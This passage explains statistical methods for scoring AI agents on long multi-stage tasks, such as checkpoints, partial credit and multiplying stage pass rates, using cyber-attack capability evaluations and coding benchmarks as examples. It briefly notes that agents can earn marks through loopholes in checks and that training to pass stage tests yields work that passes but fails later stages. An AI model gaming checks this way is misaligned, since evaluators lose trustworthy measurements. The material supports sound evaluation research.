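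Both comparisons are useful. Kimi K3's partial credit shows that it can do much of the preparatory work for an exploit. A skilled person might be able to finish that work, and if the model improves at the later steps, it could soon produce full exploits itself. It produced none in 41 attempts, so it had not yet done the most dangerous part alone. If the tasks are a fair sample of similar flaws and Kimi K3 is equally likely to succeed at each, the 95% upper bound on its rate of full exploits is about 7%.

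### Choosing how many points a step is worth

When steps carry different weights, w₁ to wₙ, the expected score is

weighted score = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The simplest rule gives every step the same weight. *AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), a set of 33 hacking tasks, uses this rule and defines an agent's progress rate as the number of milestones it achieves divided by the total. But someone has to decide what counts as one milestone, and splitting part of a task into more milestones gives that part more weight.

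For example, one of their simplest tasks has eight milestones at the level of individual commands, which the researchers also group into six broader stages. An agent that finds the target machine, works out the password and logs in has achieved four of the eight command milestones (50%) but only two of the six stages (33%). Reading the secret file and submitting its contents then count as two milestones, each worth as much as finding the weakness that makes them possible.

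Equal weights also overstate progress in a partial run on The Last Ones. TechInformed reports that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an agent that completes 16 of the 32 steps has done less than half of the work.

Weighting each step by the time a skilled person would need corrects for some of this. Those times are uncertain, however. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its short hacking tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI also finds that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, while they easily complete others that people find hard. A time-weighted score is therefore a better measure of how much human labour an agent could replace than of how close the agent is to finishing.

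Another option is to reserve part of the score for completing the whole task. The next table compares the four-stage agent with one that always passes the first two stages and always fails the third. In this example, the stages would take a person 1, 2, 5 and 12 hours. The completion bonus is worth half the marks, and the stages share the other half equally.

| Scoring rule | Four-stage agent | Agent that always stops after stage two |
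|---|---|---|
| Equal points | 34% | 50% |
| Points by human time | 18% | 15% |
| Half the marks for completion | 23% | 25% |
| Complete runs only | 13% | 0% |

The agent that never finishes wins under two of the four rules, but with a larger bonus it would also lose under the third rule. How large the bonus should be depends on how much a half-finished task is worth to the person using the score, so it can't be calculated.

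A safer practice is to report partial credit and completions separately. XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) does this for 108 long office and computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from several programs. Each task has about 27 checks, which the testers apply to the computer's final state in any order, so an agent can take its own route. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. If completed tasks earn full marks, the unfinished ones earned about 43% on average.

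That gap grows as tasks get longer. On the longest tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, completion falls towards zero while partial scores stay high. The agents usually handle individual actions well, but they lose track of constraints, miss messages that arrive partway through, and skip the final verification. An agent can therefore earn a high partial score despite a weakness that keeps it from finishing almost any long task.

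Partial credit also gives agents more ways to earn marks they don't deserve. The benchmark's designers give the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the check covers only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. The designers therefore test their checks for such loopholes and look for correct work that the checks would reject.

### Reporting how many runs reached and passed each stage

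An evaluator can publish how many runs reached each stage and how many passed it, instead of choosing one set of weights. Here is a plausible result for 20 runs of the four-stage agent, with exact 95% confidence intervals.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Pass rate once reached | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 22% | 6–48% |
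| 3 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 19–99% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 29–100% |

A reader can work out every earlier score from these counts. Three of the 20 runs passed stage four, so the end-to-end success rate is 15%. The runs passed 28 stages in total, an average of 1.4 per run. Anyone who prefers different weights can apply them to the "passed" column. The table also shows that stage two is the blocking stage and how little evidence there is about the stages after it.

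The two agents that average 16 of 32 steps would look very different in such a table. All ten runs of the agent that always stalls would reach step 17 and fail there. About five of the other agent's ten runs would fail at step one, and the rest would complete all 32 steps.

UK AISI and CAISI come close to this format in their detailed ExploitBench chart, which gives the number of tasks on which each model reached each milestone. If milestones must be reached in order, the count at one milestone is also the number of tasks on which the model could attempt the next, so readers can calculate the conditional rates. If a task has several routes, evaluators would have to record attempts separately, because an agent may reach a late stage without passing every earlier one.

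It would also help to record why each run stopped. If an agent runs out of tokens at stage two, gives up there or is cut off when the test network crashes, the counts show only that the run reached the stage and didn't pass it. Another column could separate these cases, and evaluators could leave crashed runs out of the pass rate. For the first Mythos Preview result on Cooling Tower, even the basic counts would have shown how many runs, if any, tested the model's industrial skills.

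## How do agents perform when each stage starts from a correct state?

Evaluators can test the stages after a blocking one by starting the agent from a prepared checkpoint beyond it. In Cooling Tower, where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, the agent might begin with control of a machine that can reach the industrial equipment.

Starting a stage from a correct state is the only way to measure an agent's skill at a stage that its unaided runs never reach. It also reduces the number of runs needed to measure stages that they rarely reach. The four-stage agent would need about 111 unaided runs to get 20 tries at stage three, but only 20 runs from a checkpoint there. If 16 of those 20 succeeded, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate at that stage would be 56% to 94%.

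### Building and running a checkpoint

Peng and colleagues define a checkpoint by the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information the evaluator reveals, and the budget. Suppose evaluators want to test stage three of a network attack, in which the agent must use a stolen password on a second machine.

To prepare the environment, evaluators first have a person or a script complete stages one and two, then save a copy of every machine. They check that the copy passes the tests for the earlier stages and that someone can still finish the task from it. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) did this for chains of software bugs. They applied the developers' real fixes in order, reran the tests after each one, and kept a chain only if every fix worked and broke nothing else.

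Evaluators also have to decide whether an agent starting from a checkpoint gets a blank history, a summary, or the transcript of a run that got that far. An agent that reached stage three on its own would have a long transcript that mixes useful discoveries with failed attempts. A blank history is the easiest to provide, but it removes the discoveries along with the failed attempts.

The instructions need similar care. An agent that starts after stage two must be given the password it would have stolen in that stage. But telling it to "log in to the second machine with this password" makes the test much easier than telling it to "take over the network".

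Starting an agent from a checkpoint can also give it more tokens than it would have had at that point in a full run. If a full run has a budget of 100 million tokens and usually spends 70 million reaching stage three, an agent that starts there with a fresh 100 million has more than three times what an unaided run would have left. Peng and colleagues recommend two comparisons where possible, one with an equal budget for each stage and one in which the combined budget for all stages is no more than that of a full run.

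Finally, the evaluators start the agent many times, each time from a new copy of the saved state, and apply the stage's usual test.

### Four kinds of help

Evaluators can help an agent at a checkpoint in four ways, which Peng and colleagues treat as separate interventions because each measures something different.

| Intervention | What the agent starts with | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
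| Reset the state | A reference state built by the evaluators | Skill at this stage after correct earlier work |
| Repair the state | Its own state, with faulty work replaced | The cost of its earlier mistakes |
| Clear the context | Its own state, mistakes included, and a new conversation | Whether its accumulated history helps or harms |
| Reveal the next goal | Its own state and history, plus a statement of what to do next | The cost of not knowing what to do |

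An agent might steal the password but crash the login service on the second machine along the way. A reset restores the service and the rest of the network to a clean state. A repair restarts the service and changes nothing else. Clearing the agent's context leaves the service down and removes the agent's memory of having crashed it. Telling the agent to log in doesn't help, because the service is still down. The same agent could pass the stage after a reset or a repair, but fail it after having its context cleared or being told to log in.

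Jin and colleagues tested the effect of clearing the context. Their agents fixed several bugs in a row on top of their own earlier edits, either starting a new conversation for each bug or continuing the same one. Average success was almost the same, at 36.5% with new conversations and 36.9% with a continuous one, but GPT-5.5 did better with a continuous conversation (46.8%) than with new ones (42.2%).

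The effect of history is easy to misjudge without an experiment of this kind. Peng and colleagues cite a test of very long software projects in which 71 runs compressed their history partway through. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused the failures, or runs that were already in trouble may have been more likely to grow long enough to need it.

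Shao and colleagues tested a hint in their memory task, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find the value it was supposed to remember. The hint explained how to tell the network's web services from its remote-login service. In other runs, the model received a message of the same length with no useful content, to separate the effect of the information from that of the interruption. The model found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the uninformative message. When they repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint made the model less likely to find the value, so evaluators can't assume that a hint that helps one model will help another.

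### Bug fixes on correct code and on the agent's own code

Jin and colleagues built their benchmark from 304 real bugs in 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains, most of them three bugs long. They tested seven models, each with three methods of managing a long conversation. In one condition, every bug started from code that contained the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs. In the other, the agent's edits carried over from bug to bug, and the agent moved on to the next bug even if it had failed to fix the previous one.

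The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier edits. The second rate was lower in all 21 combinations of model and conversation method.

| Position of the bug in the chain | Fixed from correct code | Fixed from the agent's own edits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

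The first row serves as a check because no earlier edits exist at that point, which makes the two conditions identical. Their results should match, and they nearly do. The left-hand column shows that the later bugs are not harder in themselves.

With the simplest conversation method, the agents failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of those cases (48%), the same system had solved the bug when it started from correct code. Some of these differences must be luck, because an agent that fixes a bug 60% of the time, whatever code it starts from, will often fail one attempt and pass another. Repeating the failed attempts from the agent's own code would show how many of the 318 depend on the starting state.

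Part of the gap also comes from incomplete instructions. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to an earlier edit in a shared file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the bug report named only two. The agent edited those two, and a later test failed because it relied on the changes to the other three. Starting each stage from correct code therefore gave agents the benefit of changes they had never been asked to make. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements that no agent could have inferred.

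The size of the gap is in doubt. The paper's appendix breaks down the results by the dataset that supplied the bugs, and agents lose at most 10.8 points on any dataset when working from their own edits. The reported overall gap of 22 points can't be an average of these smaller gaps. Weighting the appendix figures by the number of chains from each dataset gives about 57% from correct code and 49% from the agents' own edits, a gap of 7.5 points. Agents do worse from their own edits in both sets of figures, but the true loss may be only a third of the reported 22 points.

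The researchers also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could solve more than half the bugs when starting from correct code. This makes sense for studying the effect of earlier edits, but the 58.9% is probably higher than these models would score on ordinary bugs.

### Inherited errors and inherited style

Peng and colleagues classify ChainSWE's correct-code condition as a repair. But the condition replaces all of the agent's edits, good and bad, so it can't separate the effect of errors from the effect of working code that is hard to build on.

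In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. They ran each later task twice with the same agent and tests, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. Across five coding systems, two models and 1,996 pairs of runs, agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). That is close to the 7.5 points calculated from ChainSWE's appendix. When agents also had to keep all the earlier tests passing, the gap was 14.0 points.

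Nearly all of this loss came from code that was already broken. When agents started from their own earlier code, that code failed at least one earlier test two-thirds of the time. In one project, an agent's first change split some input into lines incorrectly. The agent then solved the second task when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own, because it reused its faulty logic. When the agents' own code passed every earlier test and didn't already solve the next task, they did about as well with it as with the developers' code. They scored an estimated 2.7 points higher with their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 6.1 points higher.

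This matters for strict chains, because an unaided run reaches stage three only if it has passed stages one and two. A prepared checkpoint should therefore be compared with the agent's own successful work, and Pan and colleagues found no measurable penalty for building on that work. ChainSWE's results fit this finding. Success on individual bugs fell by more than a third in the headline figures, but the share of chains with every bug fixed, where the agent never has to build on an unfixed bug, fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%.

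The finding may not extend to longer or messier tasks. The typical change in Pan and colleagues' sequences was 17 lines long, and each sequence had only three changes. In a messier task, such as attacking a network, an agent could pass every stage test while leaving behind locked accounts or stopped services that no test covers.

Comparing agents' results after a passed stage with their results after a failed one is a poor substitute for this paired design. In *FeatureArc*, agents met the next request's new requirements in 70.2% of cases after passing a stage and in only 22.6% after failing one. The 48-point difference reflects both the damage done by the earlier failure and agents' tendency to fail more often on difficult features. When Pan and colleagues held the later task constant, starting from code that already failed earlier tests lowered scores on the new task by 7.6 points. The effect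 could well be larger in FeatureArc, where stages depend on one another more closely, but it is probably smaller than 48 points.

### Why the 80% and 38% in SWE-Milestone are hard to compare

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes that make up one piece of functionality. An agent either started every milestone from the project's correct code or developed the project continuously, with each milestone opening once the agent had finished the ones it depended on. Agents scored above 80% when they started from correct code. The best score in continuous development was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The most extreme case was the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

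These figures measure partial credit, not the share of milestones completed. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with those it breaks:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour. Suppose an agent's code passes all 17 new tests but fails 100 (1.6%) of the existing ones. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 18 ÷ 118 = 15%, and its score is 26%. In continuous development, a fault that stays in the code can lower the score again at every later milestone. When each milestone starts from correct code, a fault lowers the score only at the milestone where the agent introduces it.

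Deng and colleagues found that agents continued to add features throughout a project while the damage to existing features built up, so the drop from 80% to 38% doesn't mean that agents lost half their ability to write new features. In the run that scored 38.03%, recall was still 55%, while precision was 37%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best continuous result on a stricter measure, passing every test in 13.37% of milestones, most of them early in the sequence.

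The low continuous result matters most to someone who wants working software, but the high independent score is better evidence of whether a model has the skill to complete a late milestone, because errors from earlier milestones don't affect it.

### Reaching a state and finishing from it

A checkpoint can also come from another agent's run. Liu and Qian (2026) used such checkpoints in *Reach or Solve?* to find out what reinforcement learning improves. They compared two versions of a small model on household tasks, such as putting a pencil on a shelf, in the text-based simulator ALFWorld. One version was trained to imitate demonstrations and the other was trained by reinforcement learning.

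One version started the task and had up to 48 actions to reach a state exactly two actions from success. The researchers then recreated that state once for each version and gave each one two actions to finish, with the same surroundings and history. They recreated the state by resetting the task and replaying the recorded actions, checking that the simulator's responses and the text shown to the model matched the original. They also tried every available sequence of two actions to confirm that success was possible.

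Reinforcement learning improved performance on both parts of the task. The reinforcement-trained agent reached a state two actions from success in 82.5% of 120 runs, compared with 13.3% for the imitation-trained agent. When both started from the same 115 states, the reinforcement-trained agent finished 95.7% of the time and the imitation-trained agent 56.5%. The reinforcement-trained agent finished from 45 states where the imitation-trained agent failed, and the reverse never happened.

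The next table gives overall success for each pairing, counting runs that never got close as failures.

| Version that starts | Imitation-trained version finishes | Reinforcement-trained version finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 48.3% | 79.2% |

Giving the weaker version a better finisher raises its success rate from 5.8% to 12.5%, while giving it a better starter raises it to 48.3%, so most of its difficulty is in getting close. A test that began from prepared checkpoints would not have shown this, because it would have measured only the difference in finishing.

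Liu and Qian also show that dropping runs that never reach the later stage can distort a comparison. Across all runs, a better finisher adds 24.2 points more when the stronger version starts the task than when the weaker one does. Among only the runs that reached the later stage, the better finisher adds 12.6 points less, with an interval from 46 points less to 23 points more. The weaker version reached that stage only 16 times, on six of the 30 tasks, so dropping the other runs changed which tasks were compared. Evaluators can avoid this by giving both agents the same set of starting states and reporting separately how often each agent reaches them.

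The part left to finish was only two actions long, and the models were small and came from one family, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best agents. The method could still be useful for dangerous-capability tests. If one model can pass the blocking stage in a network attack and another can't, evaluators could have the second continue from the first model's run, with a realistic, untidy network and a real transcript. Copying the network's exact state would be harder than copying a state in ALFWorld, since a network has many programs running at once.

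### What a checkpoint gives away

A saved state can contain hints about what to do next. If an agent starts with one password and access to one machine, it can guess that it should use the password on that machine. In an unaided run, it might have found twenty passwords on ten machines and had to decide which to try. A high score starting from that state would show that the agent can carry out the stage, but not that it would have thought to attempt it.

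Peng and colleagues warn that a checkpoint may reveal how the task divides into stages, where a problem lies, or what the reference solution looks like. They suggest testing one version that names the stage and another that gives only the overall goal. If an agent passes 80% of the time when told what to do next but 30% when given only the goal, its main weakness is choosing the next step, and the 30% better predicts how it would perform alone.

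Some older benchmarks gave this kind of help on purpose. Cybench, a 2024 set of hacking challenges, has subtasks that can guide an agent through a challenge one question at a time. Shao and colleagues note that people wrote these subtasks. SciCode, also from 2024, divides scientific programming problems into parts and lets evaluators supply correct code for the earlier ones. Both are still useful examples of the method, but evaluators now test the strongest models' hacking ability on much longer chains, such as The Last Ones.

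A prepared start can also make a stage harder, because the agent hasn't seen how the state came about. Deng and colleagues found that at the very beginning of a project, while exploring the code, agents working continuously needed slightly more turns than agents starting fresh. From then until about halfway through, they needed fewer turns per milestone, with the median falling to about 17% fewer, because they already knew the code. An agent dropped into the middle of an unfamiliar network has to use part of its budget to find out what it would otherwise have learned on the way. Evaluators can give the agent the transcript of a run that reached the same point, though the transcript may itself contain hints.

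## Can stage results be multiplied to estimate success on the whole chain?

Multiplying the stage pass rates measured from prepared checkpoints estimates how often the agent would complete the whole chain. When successes are rare, this product can be much more precise than a count of complete runs. It can also be much too high or much too low, and more runs don't correct the error.

### The milestone method

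In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method for dangerous-capability tests that agents almost never complete. As *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes it, evaluators divide the task into stages, called milestones, which the agent must pass in a fixed order. They run the agent many times from each stage, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiply the pass rates to estimate its success on the whole task. A run can start from a person's solution to the earlier stages or from a randomly chosen record of one of the agent's own successful runs.

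Suppose a chain has four stages and the agent passes each one 10% of the time. Its end-to-end success rate is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Evaluators could make 400 unaided runs, or 100 runs at each stage. The relative error of an estimate is its standard error divided by the true rate, and here it is approximately

400 unaided runs: √[(1 − p) ÷ (n × p)] = √[0.9999 ÷ (400 × 0.0001)] ≈ 5, or 500%

100 runs at each stage: √[sum of (1 − qᵢ) ÷ (mᵢ × qᵢ)] = √[4 × 0.9 ÷ (100 × 0.1)] = 0.6, or 60%

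where p is the end-to-end rate, n the number of unaided runs, qᵢ the pass rate at stage i, and mᵢ the number of runs at that stage.

Of the 400 unaided runs, about 40 reach stage two, four reach stage three, and most likely none reaches stage four. The chance that no run completes the whole chain is 96%. If one run did, the estimated success rate would be 0.25%, 25 times the true rate. Evaluators would need about 28,000 unaided runs to match the precision of the 400 stage runs.

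Højmark and colleagues prove that multiplying pass rates from a given number of runs at every stage is never less precise than using the same number of unaided runs of the whole chain. But the stage runs usually require more attempts in total, and the gain is large only when several stages are hard. The agent with pass rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 has just one hard stage. With 20 runs at each stage, the product has a relative error of about 47%. The same 80 stage attempts would be enough for 36 unaided runs, since most of those stop early, and their relative error is about 43%. Putting 51 of the 80 attempts into stage two would reduce the product's error to about 35%.

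### Subset simulation and multilevel splitting

Engineers have the same difficulty with rare failures. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, estimate, among other things, how likely an uncertain earthquake is to make a five-storey building fail. They define intermediate failures, such as swaying past one limit and then past a higher one, and express the small probability as a product of larger ones. For each intermediate failure, they use random sampling to generate new cases that have already reached it.

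Multilevel splitting is a related method that physicists invented to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) describes it for any process that moves randomly from state to state. To apply it to an agent, evaluators would run the agent many times from the start and save the exact state of every run that passes stage one. They would copy those states until they had enough starting points, then run each copy independently through stage two. They would repeat this to the end of the chain and multiply the pass rates.

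Each stage therefore starts from states the agent itself produced, in the proportions it produces them, which a single prepared solution can't provide. Suppose half of the agent's successful runs at stage one leave the network tidy and half leave it messy. If the agent passes stage two 90% of the time from a tidy network and 10% of the time from a messy one, its true success rate at stage two, given success at stage one, is 50%. Starting stage two from a checkpoint built by a careful engineer would give an estimate close to 90%, because the network would be tidy.

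L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that the splitting product is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true rate. A single repetition can still be far off. If only four runs pass stage one, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four are tidy or all four are disordered. The evaluators would then measure about 90% or about 10%, however many copies they made. In *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016) derive a variance formula with a separate term for chance differences in which states arrive. Only more independent arrivals reduce this variance, because making more copies reduces only the variance from chance passes and failures after that point.

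Splitting also can't get past a stage that the agent never passes, because there is no state to copy, so it returns an estimate of zero. Evaluators then need a prepared checkpoint, which may introduce bias.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted splitting to small language models. They estimated the chance that a random input makes a model produce one particular token, for chances between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They studied a single output rather than a long task, and their estimates are guaranteed to be unbiased only as far as their statistical approximation of the model's internal activity is accurate. Their comparison of methods is still relevant to safety tests. Splitting often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but a rival method that tended to overestimate could do better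 when underestimates were penalized heavily.

### Other routes make the product too low

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks, four of them adapted from GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for AI assistants. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are long out of date, but the experiment mainly tests the arithmetic. They ran each task 100 times in full and each stage 100 times separately. Later stages started from the agent's own successful transcripts, with only the remaining message budget, so neither an unusually clean state nor a fresh budget could raise the stage success rates.

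They then scored the full runs in two ways. The strict score required the agent to submit the right value at every stage, in order. The other required only the right final answer.

| Task | Product estimate | Full runs, strict score | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 25% | 27% | 29% |
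| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Debug a program | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Volume of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales data | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 44% | 46% | 58% |

Under the strict score, the product was well calibrated, and the success rate from full runs fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the product was too low on all seven. On the marathon and Collatz tasks, the rate was less than two percentage points beyond the interval, which could easily be luck in 100 full runs. The misses on the freon and scavenger-hunt tasks are too large to explain that way.

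Multiplying stage results underestimates success on the whole chain when agents can succeed by other routes. In the freon task, 91 of 100 runs ended with the right answer, but only 58 of those completed every stage correctly and in order. The product estimates the chance of succeeding by the prescribed route, so it leaves out the other 33 successful runs. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, and they expect a larger error in realistic work. For example, an agent debugging a large program can often choose which of several faults to fix first.

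The one miss under the strict score, on the task of modifying a program twice, had a different cause. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first stage, and their work was a poor starting point for the second. When the researchers reran the second stage from a human-written solution, the product rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The strict rate of 1% is very uncertain because it comes from a single success, but the example shows how much the choice of starting state can change the estimate.

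Evaluators can avoid leaving out other routes by defining stages that every success must pass through. Lagnoux and Lezaud assume this in their method, where the intermediate levels are gateways to the rare event. In a network attack, "controls the server that manages all accounts" might be a gateway, but "steals the password from machine B" probably isn't. The steps of a route built into a test range, like the one in The Last Ones, aren't necessarily gateways.

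### The faulty weighting in expert best-of-N

For a stage that the agent can't pass at all, Phuong and colleagues proposed another method, expert best-of-N. At each turn, the model writes N possible next messages, and the evaluators sort them from most to least likely by the model's own probabilities. An expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. If the expert picks number i on the list, the turn contributes a factor of

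1 ÷ [i × (i + 1)]

The factor is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying the factors from all the turns gives the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone.

The factor can never be more than 1/2, even when nearly every message the model writes would work. In that case the expert gives almost no help, and the factor should be close to 1. Ten easy turns therefore reduce the estimate to less than 0.1%. In Højmark and colleagues' simplest task, the agent had to keep doubling a number over eight stages. It succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, which is (1/2)⁸.

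The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and put some tasks in the wrong order. The program-modification task had a true success rate of about 3% and an estimate of 0.8%, while the freon task had a true rate of about 91% and an estimate of 0.2%. A table converting estimates to true rates couldn't fix this, because an easy task and a hard one can have the same estimate. Adding a trivial last step to a task, such as printing a greeting, halves the estimate but barely changes the true rate.

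Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, corrects for the expert's help by weighting each action by the chance that the agent would take it unaided, divided by the chance that it takes it with the expert choosing. Without this correction, expert best-of-N can show that a model can produce the right actions with guidance, but not how often it would succeed unaided.

### Clean starting states make the product too high

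In *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a simulated robot arm's success rate on each stage of a task and on the whole task. The arm had to grasp a wrench, fit it onto a nut and turn the nut. They tested each stage from a state produced by an expert controller, then tested the whole task without that help. They did this for three versions of the robot's software, and the products here come from multiplying each version's stage rates.

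| Version | Grasp | Fit | Turn | Product | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 87.1% | 45.7% | 93.4% | 37% | 41.4% |
| Trained to pass each stage | 98.4% | 92.2% | 99.2% | 90% | 54.5% |
| Trained to pass each stage in a way that helps the next | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 87% | 85.6% |

The product is roughly right for two versions and 35 points too high for the other. Training that rewarded only success at each stage made the robot grasp the wrench more reliably, but often at an angle that made the wrench hard to fit onto the nut. Those grasps still passed the stage test. A separate model, trained to predict success at the next stage, scored the grasps 0.64 on average before this training and 0.32 after it.

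So multiplying stage results can give an accurate estimate for one version of a system but an inaccurate one for the next version on the same task. The risk seems greatest when developers have trained the system to pass the stage tests, because passing then becomes a poorer guide to whether the work is fit to build on. This evidence comes from one simulated task, whose three stages depend on one another unusually closely. But coding agents in ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone also scored higher when they started from correct code than when they started from their own.

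A false result that looks valid can do similar damage. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided a sales-tax calculation among one to five AI workers and inserted a single false record in the correct format. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and fell most when more workers shared the job. Timeouts and tool failures, which are easier to notice, did little harm. Tests that start from a checkpoint containing only correct records would miss errors of this kind.

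### Stage rates from different circumstances

Multiplying stage success rates can also give the wrong estimate when something outside the agent's control links the stages. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that depend on the same flip of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half of the time, so multiplying their rates gives 25%. The true chance of passing both is 50% if both steps need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

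Evaluators would handle this correctly by using conditional rates from unaided runs. After a success at step one, step two would succeed every time in the first case and never in the second. If evaluators test stage two on a new network, they lose this link between the results, as if they had tossed the coin again.

Averaging over tasks before multiplying causes the same error. Suppose an agent passes each stage of an easy two-stage chain 90% of the time and each stage of a hard one 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives an estimated success rate of 25%. The actual success rates on the two chains are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Peng and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to multiply within each task before averaging across tasks.

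### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a measure of the gap between the product and the full runs, which they call the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln(predicted success rate ÷ observed success rate)

The residual is positive when full runs do worse than the product predicts, and negative when they do better. In one example, a coding agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when each is tested separately, so the product is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The agent completes all four in only 10% of full runs. The residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.41, so the prediction is about four times too high. Having four chances to fail explains the drop from 80% to 41%, but the further drop to 10% suggests that working through the whole series makes the repairs harder.

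The same formula gives a residual of 0.50 for the robot trained only to pass each stage and −0.49 for the freon task when any correct final answer counts.

If evaluators also know the pass rate at each stage of the full runs, rᵢ, they can split the residual into a sum:

horizon residual = ln(q₁ ÷ r₁) + ln(q₂ ÷ r₂) + … + ln(qₙ ÷ rₙ)

Multiplying stage results requires a strict chain with one route. Peng and colleagues suppose that the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The pass rates in full runs would then be about 66%, 49%, 44% and 72%, compared with 80% from checkpoints. The third repair shows the largest drop, but the cause may lie in an earlier stage. In the robot task, for example, a bad grasp is recorded as a failure to fit the wrench.

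The residual is often imprecise. If the runs are independent, its variance is approximately

sum of (1 − qᵢ) ÷ (mᵢ × qᵢ) + (1 − P) ÷ (m₀ × P)

where P is the observed success rate and m₀ is the number of full runs. With 20 runs at each of the four repairs and 20 full runs, the variance is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50. The 95% interval for the residual extends from about 0.02 to 2.8, so the product could be 16 times too high or almost exactly right. Nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the full runs, and more checkpoint runs would hardly help. With 100 full runs, the interval narrows to an overestimate of between 2 and 8.5 times.

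Runs that share tasks or checkpoints aren't independent, and Peng and colleagues warn that the formula then understates the uncertainty. That is right when the stage estimates rise and fall together, but errors shared by the prediction and the full runs partly cancel out in the ratio. They recommend resampling whole tasks to see how much the residual varies, which covers both cases.

Faulty stage tests alone can produce a residual. If the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct repairs, the measured stage rate falls from 80% to 72% and the product from 41% to 27%. The success rate for full runs checked by a single final test with the same fault would fall only from 41% to 37%. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with hand-written tests in 1.4% of cases and with tests inherited from the original software projects in 32.4%.

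The residual breaks down when success rates are close to zero, and if no full run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. The failures may still be informative. If the predicted success rate is 41%, the chance of 20 straight failures is about one in 38,000, so the product of the stage rates is almost certainly too high. If the prediction is 13%, the chance is 6%, which is weak evidence that the product is too high. For the chain of four 10% stages, the prediction is one in 10,000, so even 100 straight failures are to be expected.

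### Checking the product on a sample of full runs

Peng and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix the stages, the checkpoints and the prediction before measuring success in full runs. For each full run, evaluators should then record which stages the agent passed, in what order, and whether it reached the final goal.

| Result of the full runs | What it implies about the product |
|---|---|
| Many successes skip stages or change their order | Too low, because it omits other routes |
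| Stages have lower pass rates after the agent's own work than from checkpoints | Too high, because the checkpoints are cleaner or give the agent extra help |
| Stage rates match, and successes follow the set order | A reasonable estimate for this agent, task and budget |
| No run succeeds, and the predicted rate is close to zero | Unconfirmed, because the runs can't test it |

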